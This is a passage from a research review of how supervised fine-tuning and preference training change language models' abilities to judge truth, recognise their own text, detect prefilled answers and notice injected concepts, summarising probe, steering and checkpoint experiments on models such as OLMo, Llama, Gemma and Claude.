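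In the base versions of Apertus and OLMo 2, a probe trained on plain statements tended to score false negated statements above true ones. The models' main truth direction apparently tracked whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not". After SFT, the same kind of probe ranked negated statements correctly, with d' rising from −1.43 to 3.05 in Apertus and from −1.28 to 0.69 in OLMo 2. Du and colleagues' conclusion that post-training preserves the truth direction may therefore hold for plain statements, but SFT can change which statements the direction covers.

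Stitching showed that the repair occurred mainly in layers 9 to 16. From about the middle of the network, the activations on the tokens after the statement carried the repair, as they did for authorship. In lower layers, OLMo 2 and Apertus differed. In OLMo 2, replacing the base model's layer 12 activations on the statement with the SFT model's produced 82% of the repair. The base model's upper layers could already use a better representation of the statement, which SFT had supplied. In Apertus, the same swap never produced more than 23%.

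Apertus and OLMo 2 seem to have acquired a readout during SFT, because the truth was decodable before SFT but the answers did not follow it. However, a better prompt might have shown that the base models could already give answers that followed the truth. Laubrock tried putting the question before and after the statement, but reports no test with worked examples. Du and colleagues put four examples in their prompts and report good performance from Mistral 7B on negated statements about cities. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 needed neither SFT nor worked examples, perhaps because their pretraining data included text that resembles instructions.

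### Training on 2,000 labelled judgements

The training data may explain why post-training helped with judging truth but not authorship. Laubrock searched the SFT data for OLMo 2 and a sample of the data for Apertus. Both contained many requests to judge whether a statement was true (2,685 in OLMo 2's data), but the search found no requests to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text.

To test the effect of such examples, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or with about 2,000 added judgements of whether a German news article was written by AI. The labels were correct in one version, random in another, and based on a stereotype in a third, which labelled the more formal articles as AI. In a fourth version, the added examples were about the article's topic instead. The table gives d' averaged over three runs.

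| Texts judged | Nothing added | Correct labels | Stereotype | Random labels | Topic question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New articles from the same source | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the answers on the newspaper segments and textbook summaries, even though different AI models had written those texts. On the chats, the same training pushed accuracy below chance. The model had learned a rule for telling AI news from human news, and that rule fails on chat messages.

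Laubrock also checked whether the training had used a signal that was already in the base model. A probe for AI-written news, fitted to the base model, predicted how the trained model would rank individual chats with a rank correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.32 for a word-count classifier trained on the same news. When the model was trained on random labels instead, the probe's correlation was 0.04. Probes at the positions of the text performed almost the same after training as before. This is good evidence that the signal came from pretraining and that fine-tuning connected it to the answer.

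The result also suggests that a model trained to monitor itself can do almost perfectly on questions like those in its training data and still do worse than chance on another kind, even though it has a usable signal for both.

The study doesn't explain why ordinary post-training made authorship judgements worse. The model trained only on the 20,000 conversations stayed close to the base model, whereas the official SFT, with about 940,000 conversations, lowered d' on the newspaper segments and textbook summaries to about −0.5. Laubrock also used only one base model and trained it with LoRA, which may change a model less than full fine-tuning does.

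### Failing to recognize one's own messages

These experiments are only indirect evidence about self-monitoring, because a program that counts words can often judge authorship without access to a model's internal states. They show that SFT can improve or impair the readout of a signal, but separate tests are needed to establish whether it does so for signals about the model itself.

A pilot experiment tested something closer to self-monitoring. Laubrock asked four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the AI chat messages, to judge whether messages were AI or human, using five versions of the prompt. GPT-5.4 labeled at most 7% of its own messages as AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. At least for Claude, these low rates were largely due to a default of answering "human". Its confidence ratings still separated AI from human messages, with an AUROC between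 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt. *C-ReD* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, also found that models generally failed to detect AI text, including their own, but did much better when the prompt described the style or subject area.

Newer models do much better on longer texts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single document and a simple prompt. Accuracy at telling human from AI prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 also named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These results don't conflict with Laubrock's, because the documents averaged 751 words and Laubrock used 25-word messages.

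These results show that a model can still judge authorship very well after post-training. Without testing the base versions, nobody can tell whether post-training helped or hurt these models. Naming the right company is also weak evidence of self-knowledge, because a model can learn from its training data how each company's models write. Asking a model to pick out its own writing is a more direct test, and post-training seems to have helped at least one Llama model do this.

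## Recognizing one's own text

A language model keeps no memory of the texts it wrote in earlier conversations, so it can only recognize them by their wording and content. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of cognitive abilities in language models, defines self-recognition in this way. The task requires noticing that two authors write differently and knowing which of them is oneself. Base models can do the first to some extent. The second seems to come from post-training, although some of what looks like recognition in tuned models may be a mechanism that base models already have, applied to more predictable text.

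### Llama 3 8B and its base version

*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) compared the chat and base versions of Llama 3 8B. The models summarized articles and continued existing texts, then had to tell their own writing from texts by people or other models for the same task.

In the paired test, the model saw two texts and chose the one it had written. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, so a habit of choosing the first text couldn't raise its score. The chat model did surprisingly well at first, even against texts by other AI models, but it was using length as a clue because its own texts were usually longer. After the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, the chat model could still tell its own texts from human ones, though less often in most cases. It could barely tell its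 own texts from those by GPT-4, Claude 2 and other chat models.

The base model failed the trimmed test. On two sets of news summaries, it did even worse when the texts were untrimmed. Its own summaries were longer than the human ones, but it took length as a sign that someone else had written the text. It had detected a real difference between the writers but, unlike the chat model, misjudged which one wrote longer summaries.

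In the individual test, the model received one text at a time and answered whether it had written that text. The score is the share of pairs in which "Yes" was more probable for the model's own text than for the human one, so a general tendency to answer yes or no doesn't affect it. The last column shows how often the chat model's own text had lower perplexity than the human text. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a model, on average per token.

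| Texts | Chat model | Base model | Own text has lower perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 57.2% | 50.0% | 80% |
| One-sentence BBC summaries | 61.0% | 50.3% | 54% |
| Tasks on Wikipedia articles | 52.3% | 49.5% | 64% |
| Continuations | 65.8% | 48.5% | 99% |

The chat model beat chance on three of the four sets, while the base model did not beat chance on any. On three sets, the chat model would have scored higher by identifying the text with lower perplexity as its own. Its answers correlated only weakly with perplexity (at most 0.16), so it must have been using something other than perplexity.

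The activations contain much more information about authorship than these answers use. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's activations to distinguish the model's short summaries of BBC articles from human ones. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.99 even without the prompt, where perplexity did no better than chance (0.48). On similar BBC summaries without the article or instructions, Ackerman and Panickssery's chat model scored only 40.6%. But the probe learned from labelled examples and only had to separate the model's text from human text, so it may have learned what AI writing looks like in general.

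### The "self" vector

Ackerman and Panickssery then looked for a direction in the chat model's activations that corresponds to claiming authorship. They took 290 pairs of texts whose authors the model had both judged correctly, and subtracted its average activations on the human texts from those on its own texts. They also removed the parts of this difference that reflected simple word choices, such as "Yes" over "No" or "I" over "he".

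Adding the resulting vector at about layer 16 made the model claim it had written every text, and subtracting it made the model deny having written any of them. Removing the vector reduced claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%. Adding it at that layer had no effect on an unrelated yes-or-no task, although subtracting it strongly had a modest effect.

These interventions changed the answers for both the model's own texts and human texts, so they mainly show that the vector controls the default answer. There is less evidence that the model uses it to tell the two apart. When the researchers removed the vector from the activations on the text being judged, the model's confidence in the correct answer fell in 55.6% of trials on one dataset and 58.1% on another, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the removal had no effect.

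The vector was also slightly more active in the base model on self-written texts than on human ones. In the chat model, its activity on a text was correlated with the model's answer, though only weakly (just over 0.1 on the continuations). The base model showed no such correlation, and removing the vector had no effect, so the base model seems to have a signal that it doesn't use in its answer. However, the signal may reflect how much a text sounds like an assistant rather than who wrote it, because the texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated it least were unpleasant or technical.

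### Does a model need to have met its own output?

Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that a model needs prior exposure to its own kind of text to recognize it. The chat and base versions share the same pretraining, but only the chat version succeeded, and it wasn't relying on perplexity. The base model's mistake about length suggests that it lacked this exposure, since it couldn't have learned from pretraining how long its summaries would be.

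The comparison is not entirely fair to the base model. The better a base model imitates the text it was trained on, the less its writing differs from human writing. If its predictions were perfect, nobody could tell its continuations from real ones. The base model may therefore fail to recognize its own text only because that text has few distinctive features.

The base model was also at or near chance when it judged the chat model's texts, which do have a distinctive style. But it hadn't written those texts, so there was no reason to expect it to identify them as its own.

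A fairer test would first show the base model some labelled examples. *AwarenessBench* has a suitable format. The model sees one human text and one of its own, attributed to two unnamed entities, and must say which entity it is. It then sees a new pair of texts and must match each to the right entity. A model can match the texts by comparing styles, but identifying itself requires some self-knowledge. If a base model could match the texts but not identify itself, post-training would have added only the knowledge of which style is the model's own.

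Later work on a larger model shows more clearly what a tuned model recognizes. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B Instruct one-sentence news summaries and measured the probability that it would claim to have written each one. The average was about 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and close to zero for human ones, but it was similarly high for summaries by the base model. For summaries the tuned model had written while playing a pirate, the average fell to 0.05, compared with 0.89 for those it had written while playing a librarian.

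The model thus classified text produced by other weights as its own, and also failed to recognize text its own weights had produced. Its answers depended on whether the text sounded like its usual assistant character, which is mainly a product of post-training. This supports the exposure argument, but the term "self-recognition" overstates the ability.

Exposure in pretraining matters too, because recent pretraining data contains a lot of text by earlier assistants. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half of the texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts by 24 models released in 2026. It usually attributed these newer texts to an older model from the same company. A new model's pretraining data can include its predecessors' output but not its own. A current base model may therefore already know how a particular company's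 assistants write, and post-training may only have to teach it that it is one of them.

Post-training doesn't guarantee that a model will recognize its own text. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten tuned models whether they had written each of 1,000 texts, a tenth of which were their own. Average accuracy was 82.1% on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on longer ones, although always answering "no" would score 90%. When the models had to choose the author from a list of all ten, they were correct about 10% of the time, which is chance. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their choices were GPT or Claude models.

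Some of these failures come from default answers. Several models, including GPT-5, almost never claimed a text, and GPT-5 once reasoned that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain. But a default can't explain the near-chance results on the list. Telling one assistant's output from that of nine others is also much harder than telling it from human writing, and Llama 3 8B had already struggled to tell assistants apart once length was no longer a clue.

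### Lower entropy on a model's own text

A model could also respond differently to its own text without being asked about it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for this in output entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token:

H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ.

Here pᵥ is the probability the model gives to token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token, 0.69 when it splits the probability equally between two tokens, and 2.30 when it splits it equally among ten.

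The median entropy of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web text, which is equivalent to choosing among nearly six equally likely tokens. These texts differ in subject and format as well as author, so the researchers also ran a more careful comparison. Llama and four other chat models answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work, and Llama then read all the answers. Its entropy was clearly lowest on its own answers, particularly when they appeared in the assistant's turn. The base version of Llama showed almost no difference between authors on the same answers.

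When the researchers ran all five models on one another's answers, each model had its lowest entropy on its own text, so Llama's answers being easier to predict can't be the whole explanation. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion, where the entropy gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats.

The base version of Llama read answers written by the tuned version, so the comparison doesn't show how the base version responds to its own writing. The researchers' experiment with OLMo 3 32B is better suited to this question because each checkpoint read its own text. The table compares each checkpoint's entropy on that text with its average entropy on the other models' answers.

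| Checkpoint | In the assistant's turn | In the user's turn or without chat formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Base | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| After SFT | Lower on its own text | Higher on its own text |
| After DPO | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with a wider gap |

The effect thus first appears during SFT, but only in the assistant's role. DPO extends it to text outside that role, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers strengthens it.

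The comparison across stages is limited because each checkpoint reads its own new answers, while the other models' answers stay the same. If DPO made OLMo's answers more uniform, OLMo's entropy on them could fall in every format without any improvement in recognition. Having other models read the answers from each stage would help check this. OLMo is also the only model the researchers tested at each stage.

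Role-play had less effect here than on explicit claims. When all five models played a pirate, or all played a scientist, each still had its lowest entropy on its own text. Within Llama, entropy was lower when the same character wrote and read the text, and lowest when that character was the default assistant.

### How surprise changes entropy

G. and Lindsey suggest that part of the effect comes from surprise. The surprise of a token is S = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token before reading it. When a model samples its own text, the average surprise equals the entropy of its predictions. Text by another author usually has higher average surprise. If surprising input raises the entropy of the model's later predictions, that entropy will tend to be lower on the model's own text, even if nothing in the model represents "I wrote this".

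To measure this link, the researchers took a fixed context, recorded the entropy H of the model's next prediction, and added one token. They chose tokens ranging from the model's top choice to much less likely ones and recorded the new entropy, H′, after each. The results roughly fit a straight line:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β.

The slope, a, measures how strongly the model reacts to a token that is more or less surprising than expected. The intercept, β, is the relative change in entropy after a token that is exactly as surprising as expected.

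The researchers fitted this line for the tuned Llama at the start of a chat answer, and for both the tuned and base Llama on web text. The slope was similar in all three cases. The intercept was near zero for both models on web text, but strongly negative for the tuned model in chat.

In an invented example, entropy is 1 nat, the slope is 0.2, and the next token has a surprise of 2 nats. On web text, with an intercept of zero, entropy rises by 20% to 1.2 nats. In chat, with an intercept of −0.5, it falls by 30% to 0.7 nats. The tuned model's entropy responds to surprise about as strongly in both settings, but it falls in chat because the intercept is lower.

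The similar slope is good evidence that the reaction to surprise comes from pretraining. The difference in intercept is harder to interpret, because it could come partly from the position in the text or the format rather than from post-training. The chat measurements all came from the first token of an answer, where choosing an opening may settle much about the answer at once, while the web measurements came from passages of ordinary text. The experiment also included no test of the base model on the chat prompts.

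Steering experiments support a causal role for surprise. The researchers found directions in the activations that track how surprising the latest token was, and pushing activations towards higher surprise raised the entropy of the output. Other directions tracked the model's entropy, but steering along them hardly changed the output, so the model's next prediction barely depends on this representation of its own uncertainty.

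### Detecting a prefilled answer

Prefilling means writing the beginning of a model's answer and letting the model continue. Safety researchers use it to see how a model behaves after a harmful or unusual start. Detecting a prefill is a form of self-recognition within a single conversation, where the model may still have information about what it was going to write.

G. and Lindsey first showed that tuned models settle on a topic early. They gave the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B open-ended requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and sampled 50 answers to each. In all eight subject areas, the tuned model's answers concentrated on far fewer topics than the base model's.

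They then prefilled the answer with a specific topic, such as "Haggis is". The tuned model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher when the prompt was the open request than when it was a request to describe haggis. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because the prefilled words narrowed down a choice it hadn't yet made.

In the main experiment, the researchers told the tuned model that there was a 50% chance they had written the start of its answer, and asked it after it finished whether they had. They then replaced the model's stored activations for the user's request with activations from a different request.

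Replacing the stored open request with the request to describe haggis changed the verdict in both directions. When the model had freely chosen a food, the replacement made it wrongly report a prefill. This happened in all eight subject areas for at least one choice of when to begin the replacement. When the answer had begun with the prefilled "Haggis is", the replacement made the model less likely to report a prefill. In the five areas where short prefills had reliably triggered detection, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to 0.16 in one area and below 0.01 in the other four.

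The replacement worked even when it began after the answer was complete, just as the model started to analyse it. The model therefore makes the comparison when it judges the answer, rather than just recalling a judgement it made while writing. To test whether the comparison uses surprise or entropy, the researchers split the effect of the replacement into a part along their surprise and entropy directions and a remainder. The remainder reproduced the whole effect on the verdict, and the part along those directions had no effect on it. The verdict thus seems to arise through a different mechanism from the lower entropy on a model's own text.

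G. and Lindsey interpret the stored activations as the model's intention. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism for self-recognition, in which a model checks whether its earlier intentions match the text it produced. But the activations stored for a request also contain the request itself. After the replacement, the model is in effect comparing a request to describe haggis with an answer about another food, a mismatch any reader would notice. Even without the replacement, "Haggis is" is an odd way to begin an answer to "Think of a food". In the researchers' example of an unprefilled answer, the model begins by stating which concept it has chosen. The experiment shows that the verdict depends on comparing the request with the answer, but a reader with no access to the model's intentions could make much the same comparison.

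Follow-up work also complicates the idea of separate routes. G. steered the same Llama model along an entropy direction while it judged single summaries. Before steering, the average probability of claiming authorship was 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for human ones. Strong steering towards low entropy raised both to about 0.99, and steering towards high entropy lowered both to about 0.05. Entropy-related activations can therefore influence explicit claims, at least in this task. But both probabilities moved together, so the steering changed the model's default answer and destroyed its ability to tell the two kinds of summary apart. The model also denied writing famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, on which its entropy is very low, so it doesn't treat every predictable text as its own.

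Frontier models can also detect prefills, but they often rely on superficial cues. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used prefills that argued against a model's usual preference on harmless questions, such as whether it prefers indie games or blockbusters. Asked afterwards whether any of the text was planted, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the prefills, depending on where they appeared, with no false alarms. With stronger prompting, it detected 95% of those placed in its reasoning. The low initial rates therefore came partly from the model's strong tendency to claim the text as its own.

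Models detected planted reasoning more often when another model had rephrased it, and less often when the planted text imitated their own responses. In one test, hidden formatting tags revealed which text was planted. Models could also return to their usual preference without reporting a prefill, or report one and still continue with the planted preference. Across models, reporting a prefill and returning to the usual preference were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). These experiments didn't include base models, so they can't show where the ability comes from.

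### Amplification or a new ability

There is a good case that the elicitation hypothesis explains the entropy effect. When the base Llama generated text at a low temperature, which favours its most likely tokens, its entropy fell as the text went on. At high temperatures, its entropy rose. The base model thus already had a mechanism that turns predictable input into confident output. G. and Lindsey suggest that post-training could make the model more confident in assistant text. The text it writes would then contain fewer surprises, and the existing mechanism would lower its entropy further.

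*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) provides independent support. The researchers measured the effective number of next tokens a model chooses between, which is the exponential of its average entropy. Tuning typically cut this number by a factor of two to five, but the number also tended to fall over the course of an answer in both base and tuned models. When they replaced a model's earlier text with random tokens, the number jumped and then fell again, with or without tuning.

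In another experiment, a small tuned model supplied single words whenever the base version of Llama 3 70B was unsure. These words, most of them early in the answer, were enough to lower the base model's entropy. The base model could therefore already produce confident, assistant-like continuations when given these words.

The training data supports the same conclusion. G. and Lindsey classify both SFT and DPO as off-policy, meaning that the model doesn't learn from text it samples during training. Yet SFT produced the entropy effect in the assistant's role and DPO extended it, so a model doesn't have to train on its own output to respond differently to it. The exposure argument holds only in a looser form, in which the model needs prior exposure to the kind of text it will later write.

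Amplification doesn't explain all the results, however. Yang and colleagues compared a model's own text with random tokens, which differ from it much more than two assistants' answers to the same question differ from each other. The base models in G. and Lindsey's experiments showed little or no sign of distinguishing between such answers.

Tuning also changed how Llama represents surprise and entropy. When the tuned model read web text, most of the directions for these quantities were similar to the base model's. When it read its own answers, the directions were quite different from the base model's. They also differed between its own answers and those of a small Qwen model in the same chat format. This difference could be a new signal of authorship or a by-product of how predictable the text is. Steering along the new entropy directions had almost no effect on the output.

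The case that post-training creates an ability is stronger for recognizing one's own text. A model doesn't have the assistant's style until post-training gives it that style, so the base model can't already know that the style is its own. Post-training has to supply that fact, even if the base model can already recognize the style in other assistants' text. It is unclear whether post-training also has to build the computation that uses the fact. If a few labelled examples of the tuned model's writing were enough for the base model to recognize that model's writing in new texts, post-training would only need to supply the fact.

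## Detecting an injected concept: the training stage at which it appears

A model can often recognize its own text from clues that any reader could see. Concept injection avoids these clues by changing the model's activations instead of the text. Researchers add the activation pattern for a concept such as bread while the model reads an unrelated prompt, then ask whether it notices anything. Some tuned models can detect the injected concept, but none of the base models tested so far can. In OLMo 3.1, which has public checkpoints from each stage of post-training, the ability first appears with DPO.

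### How concept injection works

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To build a vector for bread, he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, just before the answer. He then subtracted its average activations for the same prompt with other words. During a trial, he added this vector, v, to the activations at the same layer:

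h ← h + α · v.

Here h is the model's activations and α is the strength of the injection. The injection starts just before the question and continues through the answer.

In the prompt, a researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. Another language model grades the answer. To count as a success, the answer must be coherent, name the right concept, and say yes before mentioning the concept. After one injection of "amphitheaters", Claude denied noticing anything, wrote about its "typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought. This answer fails because Claude could have inferred the injection from its own words.

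Naming the concept is weak evidence of self-monitoring. Injecting a vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely whatever the question, so a model can name the concept without noticing the injection. The vector doesn't directly make the answer "yes, I detect an injected thought" more likely. To give that answer only when there is an injection, the model needs some way to tell that its activations don't fit the conversation.

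Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that a model can detect an injected concept without correctly naming it. When the tuned model Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. When they stopped the injection before the answer began, the model still detected about as many injections, but it mentioned the right concept much less often for injections in the later layers.

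### Results for Claude

Lindsey tested nine production models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, on 50 concepts. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Opus 4 was the other strong performer. No production model reported an injection in 100 control trials. Adding half a false alarm to avoid an infinite value gives Opus 4.1 a d' of about 1.7, but this figure is somewhat inflated because the best layer and strength were chosen after the results were known.

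Several checks make it less likely that a general tendency to say yes explains the results. The same vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions whose right answer was no. Random vectors had an effect only at about four times the usual strength, and then on 9 of 100 trials. The model might also say yes because that gives it a chance to talk about the concept, so Lindsey changed the prompt to let a model that answered no talk about any concept. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

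Anthropic also has "helpful-only" variants of these models, whose post-training discourages refusals. Some of them often reported injections on control trials, but the variants of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 still reported an injection significantly more often when there was one. Some older production models were reluctant to take part, and their helpful-only variants did better. Each variant shares a base model with its production version, so the differences between the two must come from post-training. Lindsey cautions that differences between tuned models with different base models could come from pretraining, post-training or both.

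None of the base models scored above zero, and they generally had high false-alarm rates. Lindsey concludes that post-training is "key to eliciting" the ability. But his score counts only hits that also named the right concept, then subtracts all false alarms, which penalizes a model that often answers yes. Suppose a base model answers yes on 60% of injection trials and 40% of control trials, and names the right concept on 25% of injection trials. It would score −15 points, even though its d' would be about 0.5. A fair test of base models has to score detection separately from naming the concept.

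### Base models and the stages of post-training

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests with 500 injected concepts, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. The tuned version reported an injection on about 38% of injection trials and on none of the control trials. The base version said yes on 42.3% of control trials and on 39.5% to 41.7% of injection trials, depending on injection strength, so it could barely tell the two apart. Its rate of saying yes was also close to what the prompt would suggest, since the prompt says that half of the trials contain an injection.

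The base model received the dialogue as plain text instead of in Gemma's chat format, but this probably doesn't explain its failure. With plain text, the tuned model still detected some injections and still gave no false alarms. It did report injections that weren't there when the prompt turned the exchange into a story or a conversation between two named characters. Small details of the prompt can also cause false alarms. The researchers numbered the trials from 1 to 10, and found that calling one "Trial 30" reliably made the model report a thought about apples.

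The researchers then tested the four public checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B. The base model and the SFT model both had high false-alarm rates and didn't detect injections. After DPO, the false-alarm rate fell to about zero and the model detected a moderate share of injections. In the main comparison, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate was −11.5 percentage points after SFT and +9.8 after DPO.

To separate the effect of the method from that of the data, the researchers ran their own training on the SFT checkpoint. They used LoRA and made one pass through 5,000 preference pairs from OLMo's public data. DPO minimizes

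L = −log σ(β · [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))]).

w is the chosen answer, l is the rejected one, π is the probability under the model in training, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one increases, compared with the same ratio under the frozen copy. β controls how close the model stays to that copy.

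| Training | Hits minus false alarms, points |
|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | −11.5 |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| Another loss that contrasts the two answers | +14.3 |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 |
| DPO on the base model, skipping SFT | +8.4 |
| DPO with chosen and rejected answers shuffled | +0.6 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | −13.5 |
| SFT on the chosen answers, with a penalty for drifting | −15.6 |
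| SFT on the rejected answers | −16.2 |
| DPO with every pair reversed | −21.8 |

Training on good answers is therefore not enough, and neither is keeping the model close to the original. The training has to contrast a better answer with a worse one and favour the better one. Even so, DPO on shuffled pairs raised the score by 12 points from the SFT checkpoint's −11.5, so part of the improvement may not depend on which answers are better.

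The subject of the answers mattered much less. The preference data covered eight areas, including code, mathematics, science and safety. Models trained without any one of these areas still scored between +8.3 and +14.2, and models trained on a single area scored between +3.8 (safety) and +14.9 (multilingual data). No area was necessary, and each was enough to produce some detection, though the safety score is only slightly above zero given its margin of error.

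These results are sensitive to β. On the OLMo SFT checkpoint, the score was +5.8 with β at 0.01, +14.4 at 0.1 and −0.3 at 0.5. DPO also helped Gemma much less. The base version scored −2.7, and the best DPO run raised that to +4.6, while Google's tuned version scored +38.2. Most of Gemma's ability must therefore come from something that this small DPO run didn't reproduce, such as more training, other data or another stage.

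Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, provide independent evidence that DPO matters. They had models write short passages about two zones with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". They then reprocessed the passages, adding a vector for positive or negative feelings only on the text about one zone. Finally, they switched the vector off and asked the model to choose a zone. The text was the same in every condition, so any effect on the choice had to come from the stored activations. In OLMo 2 32B, the effect was nearly absent in the base model and small after SFT, and it emerged mainly during DPO.

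This experiment includes no questions about the model's internal states, so a habit of answering "no" can't explain the result. But it is further from self-monitoring. The effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit, so the model seems to treat the feeling as a property of the zone. Both studies compared training stages using OLMo models, and other developers' preference training may work differently.

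### What a score below zero means

OLMo's SFT checkpoint output "yes" less often on injection trials than on control trials. It could have a signal of the injection but map it to the wrong answer, as some of Laubrock's models seemed to do when judging truth. The scoring could also produce this result, because Macar and colleagues told the grader to count incoherent replies as "no", and strong injections can make replies incoherent. Suppose a model outputs "yes" on 60% of control trials, and an injection garbles a fifth of its replies without changing the rest. Its hit rate would be 48%, for a score of −12. A model that never outputs "yes" on control trials can't score below zero, so this rule affects base and SFT models most and could hide a small real ability in them. Lederman and Mahowald avoid the problem by leaving garbled replies out of their detection rates.

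*Introspection or entropy?* proposes an explanation that could also cover the positive scores. It reports how strongly 14 open models preferred "yes" to "no", with and without an injection. Injections tended to weaken the preference in either direction, whatever the question. For example, they weakened models' preference for the correct answer both on whether the Earth is flat and on whether it is round. If this is right, an injection makes a model that leans towards "no" answer "yes" more often, and a model that leans towards "yes" answer it less often. DPO could then turn a negative score into a positive one just by changing the default answer. d' would also rise, although it is supposed to be independent of the default, because the injection acts on the default itself.

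This would also weaken Lindsey's check with unrelated questions, which counted how often the model answered yes. An injection could cut the log-odds against "yes" from 10 to 5, a large change, and the model would still say yes less than 1% of the time. Across the 14 models, the average shift towards "yes" was about the same for the detection question as for factual ones, but individual models differed widely in both directions.

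The explanation that an injection only weakens a model's preference for "yes" or "no" fits base Gemma well. Base Gemma answers "yes" on about 42% of control trials, so it has little preference to weaken, and the injections had little effect. The explanation fits OLMo's SFT checkpoint only if that model answers "yes" on more than half of control trials. It can't fully explain the tuned Gemma model's results, because weakening a preference for "no" can raise the rate of "yes" to 50% at most, and that model detected 55 of the 500 concepts on at least 90% of trials. It could still account for OLMo's scores after DPO, which are lower.

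In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) also report a result that growing uncertainty can't explain. They switched off the injection before asking the question, and a tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model still picked several of the injected concepts from a list of nine far more often than chance.

The negative scores are therefore weak evidence about what SFT models can detect. They show that an injection changes the models' answers, but they don't show that SFT reversed a signal the models could use.

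### The failed replication on Llama 3.1 405B

If post-training generally produces the ability to detect an injected concept, other large post-trained models should have it too. One attempt to repeat Lindsey's experiment on Llama 3.1 405B Instruct got no successes in 400 injection trials and no false alarms in 80 control trials. The model wrote coherent answers that didn't mention the concept when the injection was weak, and named the concept but wrote nonsense when it was strong. This result could suggest that the ability comes from something specific to Anthropic's post-training.

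However, Lederman and Mahowald found detection in the same model, using 821 concepts and a wider range of layers. The model detected 31.7% of injections at layer 30 but 4.3% at layer 70, with no false alarms in 50 control trials. It both detected and correctly named the concept on up to 12.9% of trials at layer 30 and 0.7% at layer 80.

The failed replication made its 400 injections at layer 84 of 126, to match the depth that worked best in Claude. It used only two concepts and required the model to name them. At a success rate of 0.7%, the expected number of successes in 400 trials is about three, and with only two concepts it wouldn't be surprising to get none. The replication also ran a compressed version of the model, which may have made detection harder. Its failure is therefore poor evidence that Llama lacks the ability.

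Lederman and Mahowald's higher figures also need some caution. They focused their additional controls on Qwen3-235B. At many layers, an injection made Qwen about as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At the layers where this problem was small, Qwen still reported its own injections more often than it agreed with any of the false claims they tried. But on 29% of trials at one of those layers, it said that it felt as though it had hands.

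### Whether DPO builds the ability or unlocks it

In concept injection, researchers add a concept's vector directly to the model's activations, so a base model can't fail because the concept is absent. But detecting the injection takes more than representing the concept. A bread vector resembles the activations that ordinary text about bread produces, so the model also has to register that bread is out of place in the conversation. A base model could still fail because it doesn't compute that mismatch, or because it computes it but doesn't use it in its answer.

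The results for Gemma favour the view that post-training creates the ability to detect an injected concept. Base Gemma has no strong default of answering "no" that could hide such an ability. It answers "yes" on a little under half of trials, so if its answers depended on the injection, the rate of "yes" answers should clearly differ between trials with and without one. Macar and colleagues also found that a key part of the circuit the tuned model uses for detection is much weaker in the base model.

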